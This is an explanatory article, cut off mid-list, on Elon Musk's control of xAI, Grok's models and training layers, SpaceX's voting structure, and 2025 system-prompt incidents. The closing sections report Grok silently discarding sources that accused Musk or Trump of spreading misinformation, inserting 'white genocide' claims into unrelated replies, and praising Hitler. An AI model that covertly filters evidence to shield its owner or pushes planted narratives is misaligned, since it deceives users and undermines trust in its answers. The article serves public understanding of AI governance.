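# Elon Musk's personal control of xAI and the company's safety record

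## What xAI and Grok are, and how a chatbot's behavior is set

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Grok, a family of language, image and video models and the chatbot built on them. Elon Musk, who also runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, founded it in March 2023 together with eleven researchers. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and Musk holds a large majority of SpaceX's votes. He has also directed, in public, how Grok should answer. One person therefore has unusual power over how a major AI system behaves and over how carefully its maker tests it.

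### Founding and names

Musk was one of the eleven co-founders of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and at first chaired it jointly with Sam Altman. He left its board in 2018, saying that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called for a six-month pause in developing any AI more powerful than GPT-4. Musk founded xAI the same month. Signing the letter and starting an AI company are in tension, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because xAI had no model yet whose development it could pause.

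In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build "a maximum truth-seeking AI", and he has since argued that a truth-seeking AI will also be safe. He announced xAI that July.

The company changed its name twice in 2026, to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, just after President Donald Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. On October 4, a user of X, the social network that xAI owns, asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI. Musk replied "Yes, we will make that change", and by October 10 the company's account on X had a new name. Documents from the summer use the name SpaceXAI, which SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) defines as a trade name interchangeable with xAI. All of these names refer to the same company, and xAI is the simplest.

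### Grok from 2023 to 2026

xAI showed the first Grok to selected paying users of X in November 2023, describing it as the best it could do with two months of training. These are the main language models since then:

| Model | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | First preview; xAI published the model itself in March 2024 |
| Grok-1.5 | May 2024 | Much longer inputs |
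| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Image generation |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | A mode that works through a problem before answering |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | A costlier "Heavy" version that runs several agents at once |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Fewer invented facts and a more personal manner, by xAI's account |
| Grok 4.20 | By April 2026 | A choice of single-agent or multi-agent mode |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | Better results at a lower price |
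| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Joint development with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX bought |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Longer training on technical material |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | A new underlying model and new safeguards |

Grok 4.20 came before Grok 4.3, despite the numbering. With Grok 4.5, xAI shifted its emphasis, pitching the model more for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. xAI first released Grok 4.6 to coding tools, office software and outside developers, and planned to add it to the Grok website, the phone apps and X later. So the Grok that answers people on X is not always the newest version.

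Grok 4.7 was still the current model in early December 2026. On November 10, Musk said its successor, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's rival model, Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus within two or three months (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). As of December 6, Grok 4.8 still had no official release date, price or test score (Schock, *Grok 4.8*, 2026).

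Grok's ranking against its rivals has changed considerably. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. Grok 4 ranked first around its launch in July 2025, Scientific American reported. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Scores from different dates do not compare well because the tests change. Grok 4.3 scored 53 when it was released in April (Artificial Analysis, *xAI has launched Grok 4.3*, 2026) but only 38 in the August figures.

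On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index again with harder tests. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Google came next with 50 points, so any Grok model in that ranking scored 50 or below. In mid-November, the leaders named in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with scores around 60. xAI was close to the front in August but had fallen out of the leading group by autumn.

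Figures on use are less complete. Grok Bot, a paid agent that carries out tasks on its own cloud computer, had roughly 800,000 paying weekly users in October 2026 and more than 600,000 daily users by the end of that month, according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026). Those figures exclude use of the ordinary chatbot and of @grok, Grok's account for replying publicly to posts on X. Revenue is no better a measure of Grok's reach. SpaceX's AI division took in $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 52% of the parent company's revenue, but Infobae's *Elon Musk dispara los ingresos de SpaceX a 14.600 millones de dólares* (2026) attributed most of that to renting out computing power.

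### The layers that set a chatbot's behavior

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights. The model uses them to calculate, for a given text, the probability of each word or piece of a word that might come next. The chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A developer who wants different answers can change the weights, change the text the model works from, or add a check outside this process.

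People disagree about whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The evidence changes from month to month, and Musk, as head of Tesla, has a financial stake in the answer.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. The result is a base model. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) explained that AI companies often reuse a base model across several releases. Given the question about cars, a base model might continue with another question or a long forum argument instead of an answer, because that is what tends to follow such a question on the web. But what it has learned about cars already depends on the text the developer trained it on, whether crash studies, carmakers' press releases or posts on X.

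Outsiders can learn little about how xAI chooses its training data. xAI disclosed that it trained Grok 4.6 on publicly available data, data it generated itself and other data it had rights to, with a pretraining cutoff of January 2026. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave xAI a score of zero on whether it tells users that it trains on data from their use of its products.

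Post-training, which turns the base model into one that answers prompts, has two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the model on sample prompts with ready-made answers, as described in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scorers prefer a flat "yes" about driverless cars to a "yes" with caveats, the model may give more confident answers about other subjects too.

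Scoring rules can have unintended effects. xAI delayed Grok 4.7 in September 2026. A possible reason, given in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), is that too heavy a penalty for long replies made the model give up early on hard tasks and fail to check its work properly. Habits can also pass from one model to the next. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), xAI had Grok 4.5 write the example answers for training Grok 4.6 and used automated checks to remove bad ones. If the checks missed a slant in Grok 4.5's answers, Grok 4.6 could pick it up.

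This work takes a while. In mid-September Musk expected Grok 4.8 to finish pretraining that week and begin reinforcement learning. Eight weeks later it was still in reinforcement learning, and Musk wrote that the examples for fine-tuning had needed "a lot of cleanup", according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*. (xAI had also rewritten much of the software involved, so this was probably slower than usual.)

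The system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, and changing it does not alter the model's weights. Adding a line such as "give official crash statistics before any opinion" could change the answer about cars for every user at once, and "distrust press coverage of car crashes" could change it in another direction. The @grok account and the app have separate instructions, so the same question can get different answers. xAI publishes system prompts for Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Readers can compare versions there, but they have to trust that the published text matches the prompt in use.

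Safety test results also depend on the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) notes that the company tested the model with the system prompt used in the live product. That is sensible, since users encounter the model and the prompt together, but a later edit to the prompt could make the results out of date even if the model stays the same.

Search brings in text that the developer did not write. When Grok looks something up, the software adds the results to the text the model works from, so the answer about cars may depend on whether the search returned a government crash database or angry posts from that morning. Engineers choose the search tools and how to rank the results, but anyone who posts on X can supply the material. After Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, xAI said a code update had made the chatbot rely too heavily on extremist views from X users, according to *Grok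 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. That month, users also noticed Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions.

The last layer is filters, separate programs that inspect a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A filter would let the question about cars through but should stop a request for help with a nerve agent. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card describes filters for child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons, but only on "some deployment surfaces", which it does not name. The same model may therefore have more protection in one product than in another.

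| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Teams that choose the data and run the computing clusters | Months | A few lines in a model card |
| Post-training | Engineers who prepare the examples and scoring rules | Weeks to months | A general description, and new habits once people use the model |
| System prompt | Anyone with permission to edit the live text | Minutes | Whatever the company publishes, or users get the chatbot to repeat |
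| Search and retrieved text | Engineers who set up the search, and people whose posts turn up in it | Minutes to days | Sources that the answer cites, and sometimes the search terms |
| Filters | Engineers who run the service | Minutes to days | Refusals, usually with no sign of whether the filter or the model caused them |

Different people, often on different teams, work on each layer. An owner who can give orders to all of them can influence every layer in the table.

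### Safety frameworks, model cards and safety governance

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which severe risks it tests for, what limits it sets, and what it will do if a model exceeds one. Writing this down early matters because once a model is finished, with the money spent and rivals releasing theirs, the people in charge have a strong incentive to dismiss a worrying test result.

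xAI's stated aim, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), is to reduce the risk that its models help someone do serious harm to people, property or national security, including through weapons of mass destruction. The company also counts Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because staff can watch public conversations and respond quickly. That can catch real problems, though only after users have run into them.

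A model card is the matching record for one model, reporting what the developer tested and found. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers malicious use, loss of control (behavior that could leave operators unable to control a model), and dual-use knowledge, which could serve either research or an attack in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to the Grok 4.6 card, that model scored 67.4% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, against 65.5% for Grok 4.5. xAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, and concluded that the model's dual-use knowledge stayed below the limits in its framework.

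xAI drew that conclusion itself, judging its own product against its own limits. Outside firms ran some of the tests in the card, but many were internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. Five days after the release, xAI corrected several results, including those on self-harm and honesty, and to its credit listed the corrections openly.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although other leading developers treat one as standard (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI had written one by November, when its Grok 4.1 card referred back to it. A card published after a model's release can still inform users, but it gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand.

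Someone still has to act on the frameworks and cards. Safety governance means the rules about who may decide to train, change or release a model, and who may stop them. If tests showed a new Grok giving useful help with a dangerous pathogen, and the framework called for a delay, someone would need to see the result and have the authority to hold the release, even if the owner wanted to go ahead. A rule that applies only to new models also doesn't cover edits to the system prompt, which could change the answer about driverless cars for every user the same afternoon.

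## How Musk came to own and control the company

Whether anyone at xAI could hold back a release against the owner's wishes depends a good deal on corporate law, which determines who can fire the chief executive, who picks the directors, and who can sue them. xAI went through four legal changes between May 2024 and June 2026. Musk was in charge throughout, but other people's power to challenge his control changed.

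### A public-benefit corporation for about a year

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Nevada law defines that purpose as a material positive effect on society and the environment, taken as a whole. Directors must consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, the community and the environment as well as stockholders. The company must also publish a yearly report assessing its record against a standard set by an outside body.

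These duties are fairly weak. Directors must consider the public but need not put it first, and members of the public cannot sue if they think the directors have failed. Only the company, its directors and some of its owners can sue, and xAI's dominant owner was also the person whose decisions would be in question. The statute doesn't mention AI, so it did not require Grok to pass any tests.

It could still have made a small difference. A director who wanted to postpone a model on safety grounds could have cited a legal duty, and stockholders who lost money from the delay would have had weaker grounds for complaint. Outsiders could have checked the company's conduct against the yearly report.

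xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning, as he saw it, its founding purpose as a nonprofit. The two cases differ, since OpenAI had taken donations as a charity and xAI had only taken investment. Even so, xAI's own legal commitment to the public lasted at most fourteen months.

### The merger with X

On March 28, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had bought X in an all-stock deal. Owners of both companies received shares in a new parent, X.AI Holdings. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion minus $12 billion of debt). At those valuations, xAI's owners got about 71% of the combined company and X's owners about 29%.

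Neither company was publicly traded, so whoever set their valuations had a lot of influence over how the combined company was divided. Musk had paid $44 billion for Twitter, as X was then called, in October 2022. Fidelity, an investment firm with a stake in X, estimated in September 2024 that the company had lost 79% of that value. By March 2025 investors again valued it at about $44 billion. A lower valuation of X would have given xAI's outside investors a larger share of the combined company.

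Musk controlled both xAI and X, so in practice his was the approval that mattered for their merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to buyers of its shares, lists him as a stockholder, director and officer of both companies before the merger. For accounting purposes, SpaceX treated the deal as one between "entities under common control", meaning the same party controlled the buyer and the seller. One xAI investor said at the time that Musk had told investors about the merger but had not asked them to approve it. Because xAI and X were private, neither had to publish its board's deliberations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any director without a stake in both companies reviewed the price.

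The March 2025 merger combined in one company a model, a supply of text for it, a site to publish its answers, and the staff who moderate that site. Grok already ran on X and drew on its posts, so users would have noticed little change. But X had been a separate company with its own investors and lenders. It could in principle have charged xAI more for its data, sold the same data to a rival, or removed Grok from the site if the chatbot was driving advertisers away. After the merger, nobody had a separate interest in doing any of that.

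SpaceX now presents X's roughly 350 million daily posts as a source of fresh information that Grok's competitors lack. Grok draws on these posts, and @grok's public replies join the conversation that people read and Grok draws on next. When xAI's staff decide whether to remove a post, they also affect what Grok can find. If @grok posts something that may break X's rules, the company that enforces those rules is judging its own product.

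### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, with X inside it, on February 2, 2026. The price was $250 billion, a fifth of the combined company's value of about $1.25 trillion. About ten months earlier xAI and X together had been worth $113 billion by Musk's figures. (Part of the rise was new money from investors.)

xAI needed a richer parent. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt, scant revenue next to SpaceX's, and a dependence on Musk's other businesses for much of the revenue it did have. The accounts that SpaceX later published bear this out. Its AI segment, which is xAI and X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The satellite internet business, Starlink for the most part, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. In the first three months of 2026 the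 AI segment accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending, or about 76%.

Michael Sobel of Scenic Management said that investors would have been "super stoked" about a clean SpaceX offering but were more hesitant about a combination of SpaceX and xAI, according to Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*. Their worry had a precedent in 2016, when Tesla paid $2.6 billion for SolarCity, an indebted solar company also tied to Musk, in a deal that led to a legal fight.

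According to The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the legal liability of directors and officers, Musk avoided the usual steps of a public merger by doing the deal while both companies were private. A merger between two listed companies under the same controller would normally involve a committee of independent directors, outside advisers, a formal opinion on whether the price was fair, a stockholder vote, and detailed disclosure of how the boards reached their decision. It would probably also lead to a lawsuit. In a private deal, the controller can set the companies' relative values, complete the merger, and tell investors afterward.

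The choice of Nevada may also have reduced exposure to lawsuits over the combination. Two new Nevada companies, both with Musk as majority shareholder, were formed on January 21, 2026 to carry it out. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts often examine both the process and the price when a controlling owner is on both sides of a deal. Nevada law generally holds directors and officers personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law. The D&O Diary argued that if the key approvals went through the Nevada companies, an investor who thought SpaceX had overpaid would have had a much harder case. It did not find that the price was unfair.

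Like Musk, Antonio Gracias had interests on both sides. He has been a SpaceX director since 2010 and runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, which leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements with payments totaling about $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees those payments.

The purchase weakened investors' leverage over xAI. As a separate company, xAI spent far more than it earned and had to keep raising money, so an investor who disliked its handling of Grok could refuse to join the next round. After February 2026, an investor who objected in this way would also have to give up a stake in rockets and satellites.

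### The June 2026 share offering

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026, after selling shares at $135 each. It offered 555.6 million shares, and the banks that ran the offering bought all 83.3 million additional shares available to them, SpaceX (2026) announced. The offering raised a record $85.7 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds, partly to repay debts connected with X and xAI.

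The buyers got little power for their money. Together they bought about 4.8% of SpaceX's shares. Those shares carry about 1% of the votes.

SpaceX has two classes of stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it, except in some permitted transfers, such as those to family members or trusts. As other insiders sell their Class B shares, the extra votes disappear, so Musk's share of the total vote can grow without his buying any stock.

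Musk controlled SpaceX long before its listing. Wccftech's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Stake Drops Slightly* (2022), citing filings with the US communications regulator, reported that his share of the equity fell from 50.4% in November 2018 to 42.3% in July 2022. His share of the votes barely changed, from 78.7% in 2018, according to Wccftech's *Elon Musk Now Owns Less Than Half Of SpaceX's Shares Reveal Filings*, to 78.2% in 2022.

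### Counting the votes

According to SpaceX's ownership table, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares on May 1, 2026, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. The voting figure is the average of his two holdings, weighted by each class's share of the total votes.

Musk held 85.1% of the votes, counting Class B shares by the table's method. There were 6.93 billion Class A shares with 6.93 billion votes, and 5.95 billion Class B shares with 59.53 billion votes, so Class A carried 10.4% of all votes and Class B 89.6%. Musk's 12.3% of the Class A votes gave him 1.3% of the total, and his 93.6% of the Class B votes gave him 83.8%.

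News reports had given a lower figure. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that Musk held roughly 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. Tully (2026) repeated both numbers in May in *'It's crazy': SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*. The gap probably comes from two blocks of Class B shares that one can reasonably count or leave out.

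The 85.1% includes 350 million shares that Musk has an option to buy. Securities rules count such shares as the holder's if the holder can exercise the option within 60 days, but nobody can vote these shares until Musk exercises his.

The other block is 1.3 billion restricted shares, which Musk can already vote but does not fully own until SpaceX meets certain targets. A billion of them depend on SpaceX reaching market values of up to $7.5 trillion and establishing a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The remaining 302 million replaced a pay award xAI made to Musk in November 2025. They also depend on market value, and on data centers beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Neither set of conditions covers how safely the models behave. Webull reported that Musk wrote that these shares vest only on "extremely crazy good outcomes".

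Leaving out both blocks gives figures very close to those reported in the press. SpaceX has not published how it calculated the 79%, so this is a reconstruction.

| What the count includes | Musk's votes (billions) | All votes (billions) | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options and restricted shares, before the offering | 56.5 | 66.5 | 85.1% |
| The same, after the offering but without the banks' extra shares | 56.5 | 67.0 | 84.4% |
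| Restricted shares but no options, after the full offering | 53.0 | 64.4 | 82.3% |
| Neither, before the offering | 40.0 | 49.9 | 80.1% |
| Neither, after the offering but without the banks' extra shares | 40.0 | 50.5 | 79.3% |

The 82.3% figure is the best current one because it covers the votes Musk can cast today and the full number of shares sold. SpaceX calculated it from March 31 share counts, which differ slightly from those for May 1. The restricted shares add about four percentage points to it.

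Musk's economic stake depends on whether his options and restricted shares are counted. He reported 6.42 billion shares, or 48.4% of SpaceX, as of June 30, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). That total matches the stock he owns outright plus his options and restricted shares. Without the options and restricted shares, he has about 40%.

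### How small a stake would be enough

Musk could sell a great deal of stock and stay in control. In the simplest case, where he owns every Class B share and no Class A shares, he needs just over 9.1% of all shares to hold a majority of the votes. If his fraction of all shares is x, he has 10x votes for every 1 − x votes that other people have, and 10x is greater than 1 − x when x is greater than 1/11.

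The real number is a little higher, because other people own about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept theirs while Musk sold some of his, he would need about 1.51 billion Class B shares, or 11.5% of the company, to keep a majority of all votes.

Musk can control the board without a majority of all votes. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B shares exist, and only they can remove Musk. To win those votes, he needs more Class B shares than all other holders combined. Anything above 384 million shares, or about 2.9% of the company, would be enough.

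Even if Musk sold every share he owns outright, his restricted shares would still give him about 77% of the Class B votes, so he would be choosing most of SpaceX's board with stock he had not yet earned. He can't sell soon, because he agreed to wait 366 days after the offering. The restricted shares also depend on his staying employed at SpaceX, but he decides whether he stays.

### Removing Musk, and the board beneath him

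Only a majority of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, whereas at most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive. Musk holds more than nine-tenths of those shares, so he can't be removed unless he votes for it, as Axios pointed out in *Musk declares himself CEO for life*.

Musk told investors on a Tesla earnings call in July 2025 that he wanted a bigger stake in that company, but not so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy", as *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) recalled. He does have that much control at SpaceX, where the board can't fire him.

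If SpaceX's directors believed that Musk had ordered a dangerous change to Grok, they could argue with him, vote against his proposals to the board, or resign in public, but they could not dismiss him. Musk can dismiss all of the directors, with or without a reason. SpaceX's charter lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, if the people who sign have enough votes to pass the measure, and Musk has enough on his own.

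SpaceX planned for eight directors at the time of the offering. Class B directors fill 51% of the seats, rounded up to five, and those five were Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, Gracias, the Google executive Donald Harrison and the investor Luke Nosek. All shareholders vote on the other three seats, so Musk's 82% of the vote decides those too. They went to the venture capitalists Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson.

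Because Musk has more than half the votes, SpaceX counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. It therefore does not need a majority of independent directors, fully independent committees for pay and nominations, or yearly reviews of those committees. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. Gracias, whom the board did not classify as independent, was to join the committee on pay and nominations.

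The board classified five of its eight directors as independent (Ehrenpreis, Glein, Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek), although the rules did not require an independent majority. But the classification deals mainly with financial and employment ties to SpaceX, and Musk can remove any of the five. Ehrenpreis also sits on Tesla's board, and Jurvetson did so for eleven years.

SpaceX planned two standing board committees. The audit committee, which must be independent, oversees the accounts and reviews deals with insiders. The other committee handles pay and nominations. SpaceX did not list AI safety among the main duties of either, and it left direct management of risk to the company's executives, led by Musk.

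### Texas law and the route to court

Shareholders who can't outvote a controller can sometimes sue. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Shortly before the move, a Delaware judge had struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla, which the state's Supreme Court later restored. Texas has since changed its corporate law in ways that favor management, and SpaceX adopted several of the new options.

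At SpaceX, a shareholder or group needs 3% of all shares to bring a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, for example over a deal that enriched an insider. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Of the people in SpaceX's ownership table, only Musk and Gracias, through Valor's funds, hold enough shares to sue on their own, and they are also among the most likely defendants.

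A group that reaches 3% must then overcome a legal presumption that the directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interest. It must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Carelessness isn't enough, so if the board never asked whether a new Grok model was safe and the company lost billions as a result, the group would find it very hard to win.

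SpaceX's bylaws also send shareholder claims first to the Texas Business Court, a specialized state court. If another court with authority over a case refuses to send it there, the case goes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, in Houston. These terms are slightly less severe than those Tully reported, under which all shareholder claims must go to binding arbitration. Shareholders give up jury trials either way, and they can't join together in a class action unless SpaceX agrees. The class action limit matters most to small investors, because few people will pay for a lawsuit over a few thousand dollars of losses.

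Shareholders now find it harder to put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. They must have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk holds 82% of the votes, so nobody can reach 67% without soliciting him. A pension fund could presumably solicit his support for a resolution on Grok's safety testing, but he could then vote it down.

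Federal law still requires SpaceX to publish audited accounts and disclose material risks, and directors can still be personally liable for disloyalty or bad faith. The listing also made a good deal of information public. Before 2026, outsiders had to piece together xAI's losses and its dealings with Musk's associates from leaks.

### The objections, and the case for founder control

Many investors see these arrangements as an advantage because they think Musk is better than anyone else at making SpaceX valuable, and they want him free of interference. They can point to the history of SpaceX, which was founded in 2002, first reached orbit in 2008, landed a booster in 2015 and launched its first Starlink satellites in 2019. A board focused on quarterly results might have given up along the way. SpaceX also expects its AI spending to take years to pay off, and it told investors that it may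 favor long-term projects over those with quicker returns. Musk has hundreds of billions of dollars of his own at stake, so he loses more than anyone if he is wrong.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept for the sake of argument that Musk is talented, but argue that skill at creating value implies nothing about how he will divide it. SpaceX's charter lets Musk take many business opportunities for himself rather than pass them to the company, and he is free to run competing businesses. He could also arrange deals with his other companies on terms that suit him, or obtain very large pay awards.

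They also doubt that he will always be the right leader. Musk was 54 when they wrote, and the structure has no end date. If he died or could no longer manage his affairs, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever runs the trusts that hold his shares, and SpaceX has not named those people. Not knowing who would take over is a serious problem for a rocket company, and at least as serious for a company that can change, in an afternoon, what a chatbot tells millions of people.

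The argument from Musk's own fortune holds only while he keeps the stock. Bebchuk and Kastiel warn that he could sell most of his stake and keep control, and the 2.9% figure above supports this. They add that he is not required to spend any particular amount of time on SpaceX. He spent long periods away from Tesla while he was buying Twitter and, later, while leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

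The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large asset owners, wrote to Musk and the board on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's listing. In the letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, for the extra votes to expire within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. It also asked for a board with at least two-thirds independent directors, an independent chair or a strong lead independent director, and an end to the limits on lawsuits. The letter listed Musk's voting power after the offering as 88.4%, apparently an error for 84.4%. The big public pension funds of California and New York had raised similar complaints in May. SpaceX kept both share classes when it went public.

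The seven-year limit is the most telling of these requests because it accommodates the case for founder control. Musk would have kept full control until 2033, and longer if the other shareholders were happy with him. Someone who believes in long-term plans can accept that. SpaceX instead chose to give Musk control with no date at which he must persuade anyone else. Its record with rockets is weak support for this, because it shows that a founder with about 78% of the votes can succeed with long-term projects, but not that he needed to be impossible to remove for life.

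A better defense is that nobody had to buy shares. SpaceX told investors that Musk's control would "limit or preclude" their influence, and they still paid $85.7 billion. If the terms were bad, they could have demanded a lower price or stayed away. That is a reasonable answer to investors who complain later, but not to people who use Grok or become the subject of its replies, because they never agreed to the terms.

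The objectors were concerned with how SpaceX treats its shareholders, although some investors have separately raised xAI's safety record. Giving shareholders more power would not automatically make Grok safer. Pension funds with a normal share of the votes might have pressed xAI to cut its losses by releasing products faster, while a founder whom nobody can fire is free to delay a model he thinks is dangerous, even at great expense. But more shareholder power would have allowed someone other than Musk to insist on such a delay.

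## System prompt changes and the incidents blamed on them

Musk can overrule anyone at xAI, but many other people there can change how Grok answers by editing its system prompt. In February, May and July 2025, xAI attributed embarrassing behavior by Grok to a few lines of added text. It described each addition as a mistake or a breach of company rules, never as a decision by Musk. Outsiders can check those explanations only to the extent that they can see the prompt and the software that assembles it.

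### February 2025: the line about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025. The following weekend, users asked it "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" with the "Think" setting on, which displays the model's reasoning before its answer. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reported that the reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Donald Trump or Elon Musk.

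One user then posted the line: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to the post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduced, it came from the part of the prompt that deals with search results. That position made the line hard to notice until the Think setting revealed it. Grok 3 could answer such a question by searching and then writing from what it found. If it discarded certain sources before writing, the answer would leave out Musk and Trump with no sign that anything was missing.

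Nobody outside xAI knows exactly when the line went live. TechCrunch reproduced the behavior once, and by the morning of Sunday, February 23, Grok 3 was naming Trump again.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, confirmed the change on X. He said an employee had made it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that the system was "working as it should".

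Babuschkin had a point about openness, since xAI let users get Grok to repeat its prompt and outsiders caught the line within days. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only there to stop prompt text from slipping into answers by accident. But by his own account, one employee could give Grok an instruction shielding the company's owner without anyone else approving it, so the review came from X users after the change was live.

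Babuschkin's account also leaves open the possibility that Musk influenced employees without giving orders, because an employee could have guessed what he would want fixed. The week before, users had shared answers in which Grok said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, which Babuschkin had called a "really terrible and bad failure". Grok had also told some users that Musk "spreads lies".

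### May 2025: the "white genocide" replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt for @grok. For a few hours that day, whatever the question, the account kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the widely disputed claim that attacks on white farmers there amount to genocide. When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, the account replied about that claim, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

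VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* found that many of the replies were coherent and even nuanced, with statistics on farm murders and references to the protest song "Kill the Boer". In some, Grok disputed the claim it had just raised. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes one reply in which Grok described its instruction as conflicting with its design, because South African courts and experts had called the claims "imagined". A prompt edit could easily produce this mixture. The new text put the topic ahead of every question but didn't change the weights, so the model kept whatever it had learned about South Africa.

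xAI did not publish the wording. It disclosed only that the change directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok's own replies supplied a fuller version, in which the prompt told it to treat the "white genocide" claim as true and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warned that Grok is not a reliable reporter on this, since language models often make things up. That version does fit what users saw. An invented one probably would too, because the model could read the same complaints as everyone else.

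The replies soon disappeared from X, and xAI said nothing for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounted. The company then called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies and had "circumvented" its existing review process. It made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
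- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
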